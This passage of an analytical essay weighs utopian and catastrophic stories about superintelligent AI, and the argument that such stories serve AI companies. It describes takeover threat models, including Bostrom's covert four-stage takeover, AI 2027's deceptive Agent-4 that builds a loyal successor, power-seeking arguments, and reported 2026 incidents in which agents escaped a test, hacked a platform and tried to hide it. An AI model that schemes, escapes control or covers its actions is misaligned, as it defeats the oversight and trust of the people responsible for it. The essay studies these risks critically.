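Natural catastrophe gets little attention. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could protect humanity against other threats to its existence, but his example is the use of nanotechnology in terrorism or war. Neither his paper nor the essays by Altman and Amodei discuss earthquakes or volcanic eruptions. The climate gets more attention. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* reports that in 2024 Altman listed "fixing the climate" among the coming triumphs, next to a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. Amodei expects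 AI to improve clean energy, lab-grown meat and carbon removal.

### From faster science to "anything else"

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman moves from the modest version to the strong one within a few paragraphs. He starts with faster scientific progress and higher productivity, which are reasonable to expect. He then predicts that intelligence and energy will become wildly abundant in the 2030s. With those two and "good governance", he writes, "we can theoretically have anything else".

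Altman reaches this conclusion by describing intelligence as ideas and energy as the ability to make ideas happen. But a hospital with free electricity and brilliant advice still needs nurses, medicines and a road that ambulances can use. He also mentions good governance only in brackets, though it is what many of the poorest countries lack most. He later adds another condition, that researchers first find a way to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want.

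His dates are vaguer than Amodei's. He expected systems that could produce new insights in 2026, which has come true at least in mathematics, and perhaps useful robots in 2027. He thought that by 2035 humanity might solve high-energy physics one year and begin to colonise space the next. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he said in July 2026 that we were now in the singularity, his word for the passage to superintelligence, and called superintelligence "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world".

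In July 2025, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* promised faster progress and an assistant that would help people reach their goals and be better friends, but it didn't promise to end disease. By August 2026, Zuckerberg expected cures or prevention for all diseases and wrote that superintelligence could invent an unlimited number of valuable things. Later in the same essay, he reassured workers that computing power will always be finite, so it will make sense to leave some jobs to people. Finite computing power could produce unlimited inventions only over unlimited time.

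### Problems that people already know how to solve

Measles does not fit the argument well. A cheap and very effective vaccine has existed since 1963, but the disease still kills tens of thousands of people a year, most of them young children. Some lived in places where war or poverty keeps clinics from working, and others had parents who refused the vaccine. A cleverer researcher could do little about either problem, except perhaps make the vaccine easier to deliver.

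The world also grows enough food for everyone. Recent famines have mostly happened in wars, when armies besieged towns or held up aid convoys. Everyone involved knew the food should get through, and some of them blocked it on purpose.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* makes this into a general objection. Problems such as climate change persist partly because solving them requires cooperation among many parties who are used to acting in their own short-term interest. A superintelligence would have to find a plan that works, that everybody finds morally acceptable, and that people can carry out in time with the resources they have, and such a plan may not exist.

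The paper also doubts that anyone will soon build a machine with the right abilities, but AI's progress since then has weakened that argument. The point about cooperation does not depend on it and still holds. But demanding a plan that everyone accepts is too strict, because hardly any successful policy has met that standard.

Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case of the disease occurred in 1977, so knowing the solution was not enough. People objected to vaccination throughout those years. The final campaign succeeded partly because governments paid for it, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. It also had a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a forked needle that people could learn to use in minutes. Better technology reduced how much cooperation was necessary but did not replace it.

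This is the best reply to the objection, and Amodei gives several examples. Treating malaria means reaching people each time they fall ill, so a one-time vaccine would make the logistics much simpler. Mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa because people wanted to buy them, without a charity or a treaty. Amodei argues that many objections to climate policy will become irrelevant if clean energy becomes cheap enough.

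Solar power has already tested that last idea. The price of panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s, and people who don't care about the climate now buy them to save money. Cheaper technology has made the political problem smaller but hasn't removed it, and global emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2024.

The reply works best when each buyer benefits and nobody else has to agree, as with phones. Amodei similarly observes that individuals usually adopt new medicines and gadgets eventually, while the technologies that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective decisions. Yet one of his suggestions for fighting malaria is a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population and could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. It would spare health workers from treating millions of patients one by one, but it would require a collective decision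 because mosquitoes cross borders and nobody could opt out.

Even medical progress depends on politics. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and warns that AI will overload the system unless governments reform it. Legislators would have to pass those reforms even if a superintelligence drafted them.

Some people would take large risks on the salvation story. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* cites Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who favours building data centres at full speed, despite the energy they use, because "we are never going to meet our climate goals anyway". The paper considers this gamble unacceptable because it would cause known damage for the sake of an uncertain rescue. Schmidt's reason also weakens his case. If countries are going to miss their goals with existing technology, a superintelligence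 will help only if it finds something so cheap that they adopt it anyway.

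## The story in which machines subjugate or destroy humanity

In films, machines usually turn on people out of hatred or fear, and robot armies do the killing. People who argue for the subjugation story outside fiction don't expect machines to hate people, and robots appear late in their accounts, if at all. They worry about machines that are indifferent to people but whose goals require the same land, energy and materials that people use. A company can similarly destroy a pond's frogs by draining it to build a warehouse, without any hostility toward them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about this danger since the early 2000s, wrote in 2008 that an AI might neither love nor hate people and still use their atoms for something else.

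Such a machine might actively resist people even if it were indifferent to them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts it with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or resist the cleanup. A machine with plans of its own might do both, because anyone who wants to switch it off is in its way.

The argument has five premises:

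1. Humans dominate other animals because of their mental abilities.
2. Far greater mental abilities are physically possible.
3. People can build machines that have them.
4. Such machines may want things that conflict with human survival.
5. A large enough lead in mental ability gives a decisive advantage.

The fourth premise is qualified by "may", so the argument establishes at most a risk. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, make the stronger claim that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). That conclusion requires much stronger versions of the last two premises.

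### Humans and other animals

Like Bostrom's gorillas, Carlsmith's chimpanzees are a species whose fate depends on humans. His examples of human power are Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, a pit in Utah more than a kilometre deep. He thinks the ability to plan, learn, communicate and cooperate is central to explaining why no other animal has made anything like them.

Carlsmith himself calls the comparison with chimpanzees "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. Ernest Davis made a similar objection in his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on one chapter of the book. Brains became much larger and more complex long before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power. Davis therefore asks whether a supercomputer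 might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, far more intelligent but not in control of our lives.

Carlsmith concedes that a single human with no education or equipment would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People became powerful through culture, by passing on knowledge for thousands of years and working in large groups. One member of the reading group asked why this power should be attributed to general intelligence, when the decisive change may have been a better way of storing and communicating information.

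This objection changes the explanation of human power, but it gives little reassurance about machines. A language model learns from a large part of what people have written, so it starts with much of the culture that a lone human in the forest lacks. Its copies can also share what they know more easily than people can.

The mice are a bigger problem for the argument because they suggest that power does not rise steadily with intelligence, and that our ancestors gained it by crossing a threshold, perhaps the point at which knowledge began to accumulate. A machine might cross another threshold above ours. But there may be only one, in which case a more intelligent machine would have a much smaller advantage over us than we have over chimpanzees.

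### Minds better than ours

The second premise is the least controversial. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. A computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times faster. Signals travel along nerves at up to a few hundred metres per second, and light travels through a cable about a million times faster. A computer can also be the size of a warehouse, and its owners can copy its software.

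A machine can have fast parts without thinking well, as a pocket calculator does. Better evidence that machines could surpass us comes from chess and, more recently, mathematics, where they have done things that the best people could not. But these are particular fields, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence has a single scale on which a machine could be far above us. Carlsmith agrees that intelligence has many dimensions, but compares it to housing, where a mansion can still be better than a shack even though people can judge houses in many ways.

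His argument also doesn't require superintelligence. It concerns systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion, even if they are bad at other tasks, such as folding laundry. The systems must also make plans and understand what they would gain from having power over people.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how people might build such machines. It is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI can replace the company's best programmers by March 2027 and its best researchers by August. Each model helps to build the next, as in Good's intelligence explosion, and by December the company has a superintelligence.

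Even in this scenario, progress depends on more than thinking. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and about 50 times faster. Together they are equivalent to 15 million brilliant researchers, but they have to share the computers on which they test their ideas, so research advances only about 50 times faster than before, which is still a year's progress every week.

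People have been wrong about such dates before. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the past forecasts of two of the scenario's authors. In 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo's answers implied an even chance of AGI by about 2070. By November 2020 his date was 2030, and by the end of 2022 it was 2027. It had moved later, to 2028, when the scenario appeared in April 2025, and to the end of 2030 by January 2026. Eli Lifland's date moved from 2031 to 2035 over the same nine months. The year in the scenario's title was the one its authors considered most likely, but they also thought it could happen much later. Kokotajlo's forecast moved by about forty years in less than three, so we have little reason to trust it to the nearest year.

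Since then, the predicted dates have moved earlier again. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI would make human programmers dispensable moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had so far progressed at roughly 70 to 90% of the speed predicted in the scenario. At 75% of that speed, the milestone would arrive in mid-2027. They were wrong about China, which does not seem to have merged its AI projects into one, and about how quickly AI would become a leading public concern.

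The argument contains no date, so a delay of five or ten years would not refute it. The third premise would be false only if progress stopped well short of the necessary abilities, and that looks less likely in December 2026 than it did when Carlsmith wrote his report.

### What the machines might want

Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power. Carlsmith uses this to argue for "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that capable, planning machines with flawed goals will generally have reasons to seek power that nobody meant them to have. Whatever its goal, even if it is only to make paperclips, such a machine has reasons to stay switched on, prevent changes to its goals, improve its own abilities, and acquire technology and resources.

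In one of Carlsmith's examples, OpenAI trained two teams of simple AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team earned rewards for touching the objects, but both learned to take control of them, and the hiders locked ramps in place so that the seekers could not use them. This shows that training can teach AIs to seize resources as a by-product, though this game had very few objects and offered little else to do.

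Some flawed goals do not lead an AI to seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a mistake in its goals, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. The other town would be cold and dark, but the AI would not endanger humanity unless it also tried to stop people from correcting it.

*AI 2027* explains how a dangerous goal might develop. OpenBrain trains its models to succeed at difficult tasks and to be honest, but it can check their honesty only in some areas. In the others, a convincing lie scores as well as the truth. Agent-4 comes to want to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid a shutdown. It cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about insects' preferences. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about the scenario, Lifland later put the chance of these goals at perhaps 10 or 20%.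 The scenario uses them because a story needs a specific goal, and any specific goal is unlikely.

Real AI systems have since provided some evidence for this story. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports that after AI models escaped their developers' control in mid-2026, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the escapes confirmed warnings that AI systems are unpredictable and become riskier as they become more capable.

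The main objection to the fourth premise is that people choose how to train their machines. Chimpanzees had no influence over human evolution, whereas AI companies can reward good behaviour, test for bad behaviour and start again if they dislike the result. They also have a commercial reason to do so, since few customers will pay for a system that ignores instructions.

Carlsmith accepts that companies will rarely release an AI that obviously misbehaves. He worries more about one that behaves well until it has real influence, either because it is deceiving its testers or because the tests never included the situation that would make it misbehave. He imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees more intelligent than humans. In return for food and entertainment, the animals design vaccines, make fortunes for their users and help them win elections. Cautious people might refuse to use the chimpanzees,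 but they would lose to people who used them.

This reply is plausible, but it makes the premise hard to test, because bad behaviour by an AI supports the argument and good behaviour may be hiding something. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", which is in the reading list of 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* The complaint is only partly fair to Carlsmith, who expects weaker systems to be worse at hiding their intentions, so their failures should give a warning first. If years of serious attempts to provoke such failures had found none, that would have been good evidence against him. The escapes of 2026 were evidence in his favour, though an AI can escape from a test without wanting to harm anyone.

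### From a lead to a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, to improve its own mind
- strategizing, to reach distant goals despite opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and get people to do what it wants
- hacking, to obtain computers and money
- technology research, to create weapons, surveillance or spacecraft
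- economic productivity, to pay for everything else

An AI does not need all six at the start. One that is good enough at AI research, for instance, could give itself social skills. The takeover Bostrom describes has four stages. First, people build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then starts doing most of that work and becomes far more capable. Next, it prepares in secret while appearing friendly, and finally it acts openly.

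These abilities count as superpowers only if they greatly exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. This makes the fifth premise almost true by definition, because a machine better at strategy, weapons research and business than everybody else combined would be very hard to beat. The difficult step is going from being better than any one person to being better than all people and their other machines, and the list does not show that a machine could do this.

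Other people can also change the rules, and a fortune in shares is worth something only while they recognise it. In the reading group's discussion, one participant suggested that an AI brilliant at trading shares could acquire a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before that happened, and that anyone buying shares would have to turn up in person and sign on paper.

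In another test, Bostrom considers whether a patient, united agent with no opponents could eventually take over much of the reachable universe. He thinks human intelligence would already be enough. If he is right, humanity is held back mainly by disunity and opponents, and greater intelligence does not automatically remove either.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the strongest claim about a superintelligence's power in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect it to defeat humanity as easily as a modern chess program defeats the world's best players. They argue that a superintelligence inside a computer could still affect the outside world, and they tell one possible story of how it would cause our extinction.

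The chess comparison shows how large a gap in skill can become, but both chess players start with the same pieces, follow fixed rules, and see the whole board. A program that starts with only its king cannot beat an opponent with a full set of pieces, however well it plays. A new AI would start with whatever access its owners had given it, so its chances against humanity would depend on how much access that was.

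A superintelligence might also face other AIs. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* that the scenario gives "AI superpowers" to only one side. He argues that the same rapid progress would also improve people's defences, making it much harder to kill everyone than the scenario suggests. Kokotajlo answered in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that, in the disastrous ending, nobody learns in time how to make AIs loyal to anyone, so people have plenty of powerful AIs but none they can trust to defend them.

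Given that answer, the fifth premise depends heavily on the fourth. Buterin's objection is strong if some companies make trustworthy AIs. If none do, the rival AIs would still have to cooperate against us, and Lifland thinks they probably could but is unsure. The original scenario has one clear American leader, which makes a takeover easier. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a closer race, in which two competitors are only a month behind the leader.

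Carlsmith puts numbers on the uncertainty. He estimates a 65% chance that the relevant systems will be possible and affordable by 2070. Assuming each time that the previous steps have happened, he gives 80% to strong incentives to build them, and 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones. He gives 65% to some of them seeking power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, 40% to this growing until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Together they give

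0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The second 40% corresponds to the fifth premise here. If he were certain that a serious bid for power would succeed, the original 5% would become about 13%. These are guesses, as Carlsmith stresses, but they show that someone can take the danger very seriously and still think that humanity would more likely than not win such a conflict.

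According to a Lawfare review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves several questions open, including whether an AI takeover would succeed, how hard it is to give AI the right goals, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. None of the other works settles whether a takeover would succeed either.

### Extinction, machine rule or irrelevance

In *AI 2027*, people lose control of AI long before they die. In October 2027 a newspaper publishes evidence that Agent-4 is working against its makers. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using it, because a Chinese rival is two months behind. Agent-4 stays at the company rather than trying to escape. Lifland told AXRP that leading companies own most of the chips an AI needs, so an AI that escaped would probably fall behind those that stayed. Agent-4 keeps its chips and gets to design its successor,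 Agent-5, which it makes loyal to itself.

Agent-5 then becomes the favourite adviser of senior officials, who give it more and more responsibility because its advice is excellent. AI 2027 claims that its story would work even if Agent-5 had only the political skills of an ordinary corporate lobbyist. If so, Agent-5's influence depends less on superhuman persuasion than on people's willingness to trust it. By the end of 2028, its factories are producing a million robots a month, but unlike in the film version, governments invited the robots and investors paid for them.

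In the scenario, the American and Chinese AIs agree in 2029 on a joint successor that serves their interests instead of ours. Much as in the salvation story, most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people receive a generous income although hardly anyone needs their work. In mid-2030 the AI decides that people are in the way of its factories and kills nearly all of them. The last realistic chance of keeping control had been in December 2027.

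Whether the AI would kill everyone is one of the less certain parts of the story. In August 2026 Lifland put the chance that an AI with the wrong goals would do so below 50%, even though the scenario ends that way. Sparing people would slow the AI's expansion only a little, so if it cared about them even slightly, it might move them out of the way instead. It might also spare them as part of a bargain with distant aliens who care about humans, although the two sides could never meet and would each have to work out what the other wanted. In either case, humans would depend on the AI for their survival, much as gorillas now depend on humans.

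Carlsmith's argument ends with people permanently powerless, though not necessarily dead. He doesn't assume that one AI dominates the others or that progress is unusually fast. Many systems, each with limited influence, could together produce the same result.

| Author | Power assumed | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | One AI exceeds the rest of civilisation combined in at least some superpowers | The AI controls the future and may kill people at the start |
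| Yudkowsky and Soares | Enough to defeat all of humanity easily, even from inside a computer | Everyone dies |
| Carlsmith | One or many AIs that beat the best people at some tasks that bring power, and together overcome human efforts to correct them | Nearly everyone becomes permanently powerless, whether or not they survive |
| *AI 2027*, disastrous ending | AIs far better than people at every mental task, with the trust of governments and control of factories, robots and weapons | People become irrelevant by 2029, and nearly all die in 2030 |
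| Lifland, on AXRP | As in *AI 2027* | People lose control, but complete extinction is less likely than not |

Of these versions, Yudkowsky and Soares's comes closest to requiring omnipotence, because their machine starts with so little and wins so easily. Evidence that intelligence has limits would therefore weaken their version most. It would weaken Carlsmith's least, because his machines need only be better than people at the right tasks, in a world where people have already given them access to money, laboratories and computers.

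These writers do not think the outcome is inevitable. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a safer design in time. Lifland admits that this ending depends on luck, because a few months happen to be enough. He and his colleagues tried to write an ending in which humanity needed much longer and still succeeded, but they could not make the politics believable.

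Yudkowsky and Soares want an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying it until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Kokotajlo presents the plan as a proposal, not a prediction, according to a summary of a podcast interview with him by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

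## The view that these stories serve the people who tell them

Some of the best-known tellers of both stories run AI companies. Altman and Amodei promise cures and abundance, and in May 2023 both signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics of the industry argue that the companies profit from both stories, because a machine that could save or destroy the world sounds far more valuable than one that writes good software, and its builders sound far more important.

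O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay of December 2025, makes the fullest version of this case. He lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork. His essay combines four claims:

1. The stories bring the companies money and status.
2. They make the builders look like the only people competent to guard humanity.
3. They draw attention away from harm that AI does now.
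4. They make superintelligence seem inevitable.

The critics disagree about whether anyone intends these effects. O'Sullivan thinks the effects are intended and describes the stories as a strategy for power. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, considers guessing what executives believe a waste of time, since the talk is convenient for them whether or not they believe it. The science writer Philip Ball thinks many of the people who give warnings are sincere. Proof of their sincerity would weaken O'Sullivan's argument but not Lennard's, because sincere people can also be useful to their employers.

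### Money and status

Investors normally want to know when a company will make a profit. O'Sullivan argues that a company building "humanity's last invention" can avoid this question, and he uses this to explain why Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI and why OpenAI was worth $500 billion by some estimates.

Frightening stories about AI might promote it as effectively as hopeful ones. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who say their product could wipe out humanity are also saying that their work deserves unprecedented investment. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a product's power but calls that power harmful. This suspicion dates back at least to ChatGPT's first year, when Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* summed up OpenAI's approach as "The paranoia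 is the marketing."

The salvation story is plainly connected with money, since Amodei made his November 2026 video about curing cancer for people who might buy Anthropic's shares. The connection is much less clear for the subjugation story. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a company selling a microwave oven that leaves the whole family unable to work and might also kill them. But his joke is about customers, and an investor might like a product because it replaces workers.

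Of the four claims, this is the easiest to test, and the evidence so far is mixed. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, recalls that talk of extinction was widespread in 2023 and then died down. But OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later, so it did not depend on constant fear. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell in September 2026 during a new wave of warnings, although share prices can move for many reasons over a few days. The French company Mistral has raised billions of euros under a chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who dismisses talk of AGI as an attempt to create God, but a critic could also cite the fact that Mistral is worth a small fraction of what OpenAI is.

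A proper test would give investors the same business plan with one of three introductions, chosen at random. One would promise cures, another would warn of extinction, and the third would mention only sales. If the warning raised the amount they offered to invest, Seymour would be right about fear.

### The reluctant guardians

According to O'Sullivan, executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians. They say someone will build superintelligence, so it had better be a careful company. That company must then move fast to stay ahead of careless ones, and it needs a lot of capital and little interference.

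In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) extends this to the law. He reports that leading companies argue governments should license only prominent developers, which have strong internal controls, because not every developer would be able or willing to make AGI safe. Grba answers that engineers who keep building something they call dangerous give people reason to doubt their judgement. He also criticises existential risk studies, the academic field concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Technology entrepreneurs have funded it generously, and some of its leading thinkers have become advisers to AI companies and governments. Grba grants that views within the field differ, and much of his evidence against it comes from its own members.

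O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman because it doubted his honesty. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. O'Sullivan concludes that the companies drop their concern for humanity when it conflicts with profit. The episode shows that a board with a duty to humanity could not restrain the company. It is weaker evidence of whether the warnings were sincere, since the board's stated complaint was about Altman's honesty, not a dangerous model.

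If the companies were using warnings to win a protected position, they should welcome the laws that the warnings support. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. In 2026 the notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, listed a news headline about OpenAI backing a bill to limit liability for "AI-Enabled Mass Deaths". These actions count against the theory that the companies want strict licensing. They fit a strategy in which executives call for regulation in general but resist specific rules.

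O'Sullivan's own evidence also weakens his argument. He complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, placed its most forceful obligations on developers of very large models. Those are the companies that supposedly gain from the stories, and the order required them to share technical information with the government. If warnings lead to rules like these, they are a poor way for the companies to avoid regulation.

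Lobbying records could test the claim further by showing whether the companies that warn the most strongly support binding rules when legislators propose them, and whether they ask for terms that smaller rivals could not meet. Polls could show whether people trust an executive more after hearing a warning, though they may trust the executive less. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who seem baffled that people believed their warnings.

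### Harm that AI does now

O'Sullivan writes that handheld devices in Amazon's warehouses direct workers' movements, monitor their toilet breaks and automatically dismiss those who fall behind. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at violent and abusive material so that AI systems can learn to filter it. Police forces use software to decide which neighbourhoods to patrol. None of this requires AGI, but O'Sullivan thinks the prospect of superintelligence makes such problems look small, because there seems little reason to reorganise a workplace if work is about to disappear.

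Lennard finds the timing suspicious, since Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for slower AI development in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with American cigarette makers, whose executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. In his view, AI companies protect themselves by publicising so many future risks that people overlook the present ones. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because AI companies advertise the danger of their product instead of casting doubt on it as the cigarette makers did, and that seems unlikely to keep regulators away.

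Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, looks at how reporters described an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Reporters wrote that the model had "gone rogue". Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames the company's poor security, pointing out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, draws a more worrying lesson from the same incident, because some 1,200 agents planned the hack together and then tried to cover it up. Both can be right, since poor security explains how the agents got out but not why they tried to cover up the hack.

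Fiction contributes to the same confusion, according to Alex Cranz in The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026). In *Cupertino*, a legal drama by Robert and Michelle King, an AI character called Bo wants its trust and safety team rehired in time to avert an AI apocalypse. Cranz thinks the Kings, who usually portray technology well, have repeated a fear that AI's makers encourage as part of a three-year branding exercise. A series about missing safety staff is an odd way to promote the industry. But Bo does follow the old pattern of a single machine with a will of its own, which makes better television than a dispute over copyright or a data centre's water supply.

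The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms can be tested, and researchers have begun to do so in experiments on readers. If attention to one danger comes at the expense of attention to another, as the claim assumes, then coverage of present harms, money for groups that fight them and legislation against them should all shrink when talk of extinction grows. O'Sullivan mentions the European Union's AI Act as a law partly concerned with the distant future, but most of the act covers present uses, such as software that selects job applicants, so European legislators evidently considered both.

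In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) argue for shifting attention from the worst possible outcome to how institutions use AI now, because any future AI will have to develop out of those arrangements. This reason for studying present systems does not depend on the claim that takeover stories are a distraction. People who fear a takeover could accept it, since a machine's power depends partly on what people have already connected it to.

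### Inevitability

O'Sullivan calls his last claim the "manufacture of inevitability". As executives repeat that AGI is coming, investors fund it, researchers join the companies where the future seems to be happening, and governments avoid rules that might hold back their own country's firms. Other kinds of AI research lose money and staff, so the prediction helps make itself true. O'Sullivan adds that if the plan fails, investors will have had their chance at a fortune, but the public will be left with much of the cost of the data centres.

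In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), Ball calls something similar "narrative capture". He argues that the industry has set the terms of debate by combining old stories about intelligent machines with a myth of brilliant inventors and a belief that technology advances as if by a law of nature.

O'Sullivan thinks the usual forecast of AGI in five to 20 years is suspiciously convenient, because the date is near enough to justify spending but too far away for anyone to have to answer for it. He says forecasters have kept postponing it since the middle of the twentieth century. That is a fair criticism of Good's generation, but less fair to recent forecasters such as Kokotajlo, whose expected date is now decades earlier than it was in 2018 and can soon be checked.

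The subjugation story also does not depend on superintelligence being inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to make sure that nobody builds it. The AI companies make the argument that someone will build it anyway, because they need to explain why they continue their work.

A story also cannot make an impossible machine work. John Keely, an inventor in Philadelphia, took investors' money from the 1870s until he died in 1898 for a motor that supposedly drew a mysterious force from water. The investors believed in it, but it never ran a train. Belief can determine which possible machines people build first, but not what a superintelligence could do.

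Researchers can test only parts of this claim. They could tell some survey respondents that AGI is inevitable and see whether this makes them less willing to regulate it. But nobody can observe how AI would have developed if no one had predicted superintelligence, so the larger claim about history will probably remain a matter of judgement.

### Who counts as an expert

Ball quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Journalists tend to assume that the people who build AI know best what it will do to the world. Ball thinks working in the industry makes those builders less reliable. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Hanna and Bender want policy to rest on solid research that includes social science.

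Their complaint is reasonable because a prediction of human extinction draws on several subjects besides AI. An engineer at an AI company may know better than anyone outside it how an unreleased model behaves in tests, but has no such advantage in judging whether a government would give the model control of its factories, or how quickly a laboratory could make a new virus. Optimistic predictions also depend on knowledge of other fields. Ball mentions Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whose forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade dismays people who develop drugs.

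The rule also limits the critics, because a linguist or science writer who has never used the strongest internal models is badly placed to say what they cannot do. Independence does not guarantee expertise either. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, had no shares to promote when she guessed in 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was perhaps 15%, but her expertise is in competition law.

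### What a motive can prove

The warnings are much older than the companies. Butler wrote about machine supremacy in 1863, and Bostrom described his paperclip machine in 2003, twelve years before Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI and eighteen before Amodei and others founded Anthropic. According to the record on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger gave this reason when he told Canada's parliament that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false". O'Sullivan tells much the same history himself. This history rules out the theory that the companies invented the danger, though they could still have found an old idea useful.

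Yudkowsky and Soares make the fullest reply in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on their book's website. They say that they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also accuse the companies of playing the danger down. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. They write that when he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and other concerns but left that one out. He signed the statement on extinction later the same month, so he was not hiding his concern, but if he had thought fear would help him sell AI, he would have raised the threat with the senators.

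Some people have left jobs or risked money so that they could give warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. According to Samuel Marks, a team leader at Anthropic quoted in Fortune (2026), the company's more senior employees are more worried. This is weaker evidence, because senior employees usually also own more shares.

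A better reason to doubt the executives is that they keep building AI. One might expect someone who really believed a machine would kill everyone to stop making it. Krueger thinks they are frightened and would like somebody to end the race, but don't believe anyone will. This is psychologically plausible, but an insincere executive would also want people to believe it.

Even proof that every executive was lying would not show that AI is safe. A locksmith who warns about burglars will sell more locks, and there are still burglars. The effect of a warning on a listener's beliefs follows from a standard rule of probability:

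odds of danger after the warning = odds before × *P*(warning | danger) / *P*(warning | no danger)

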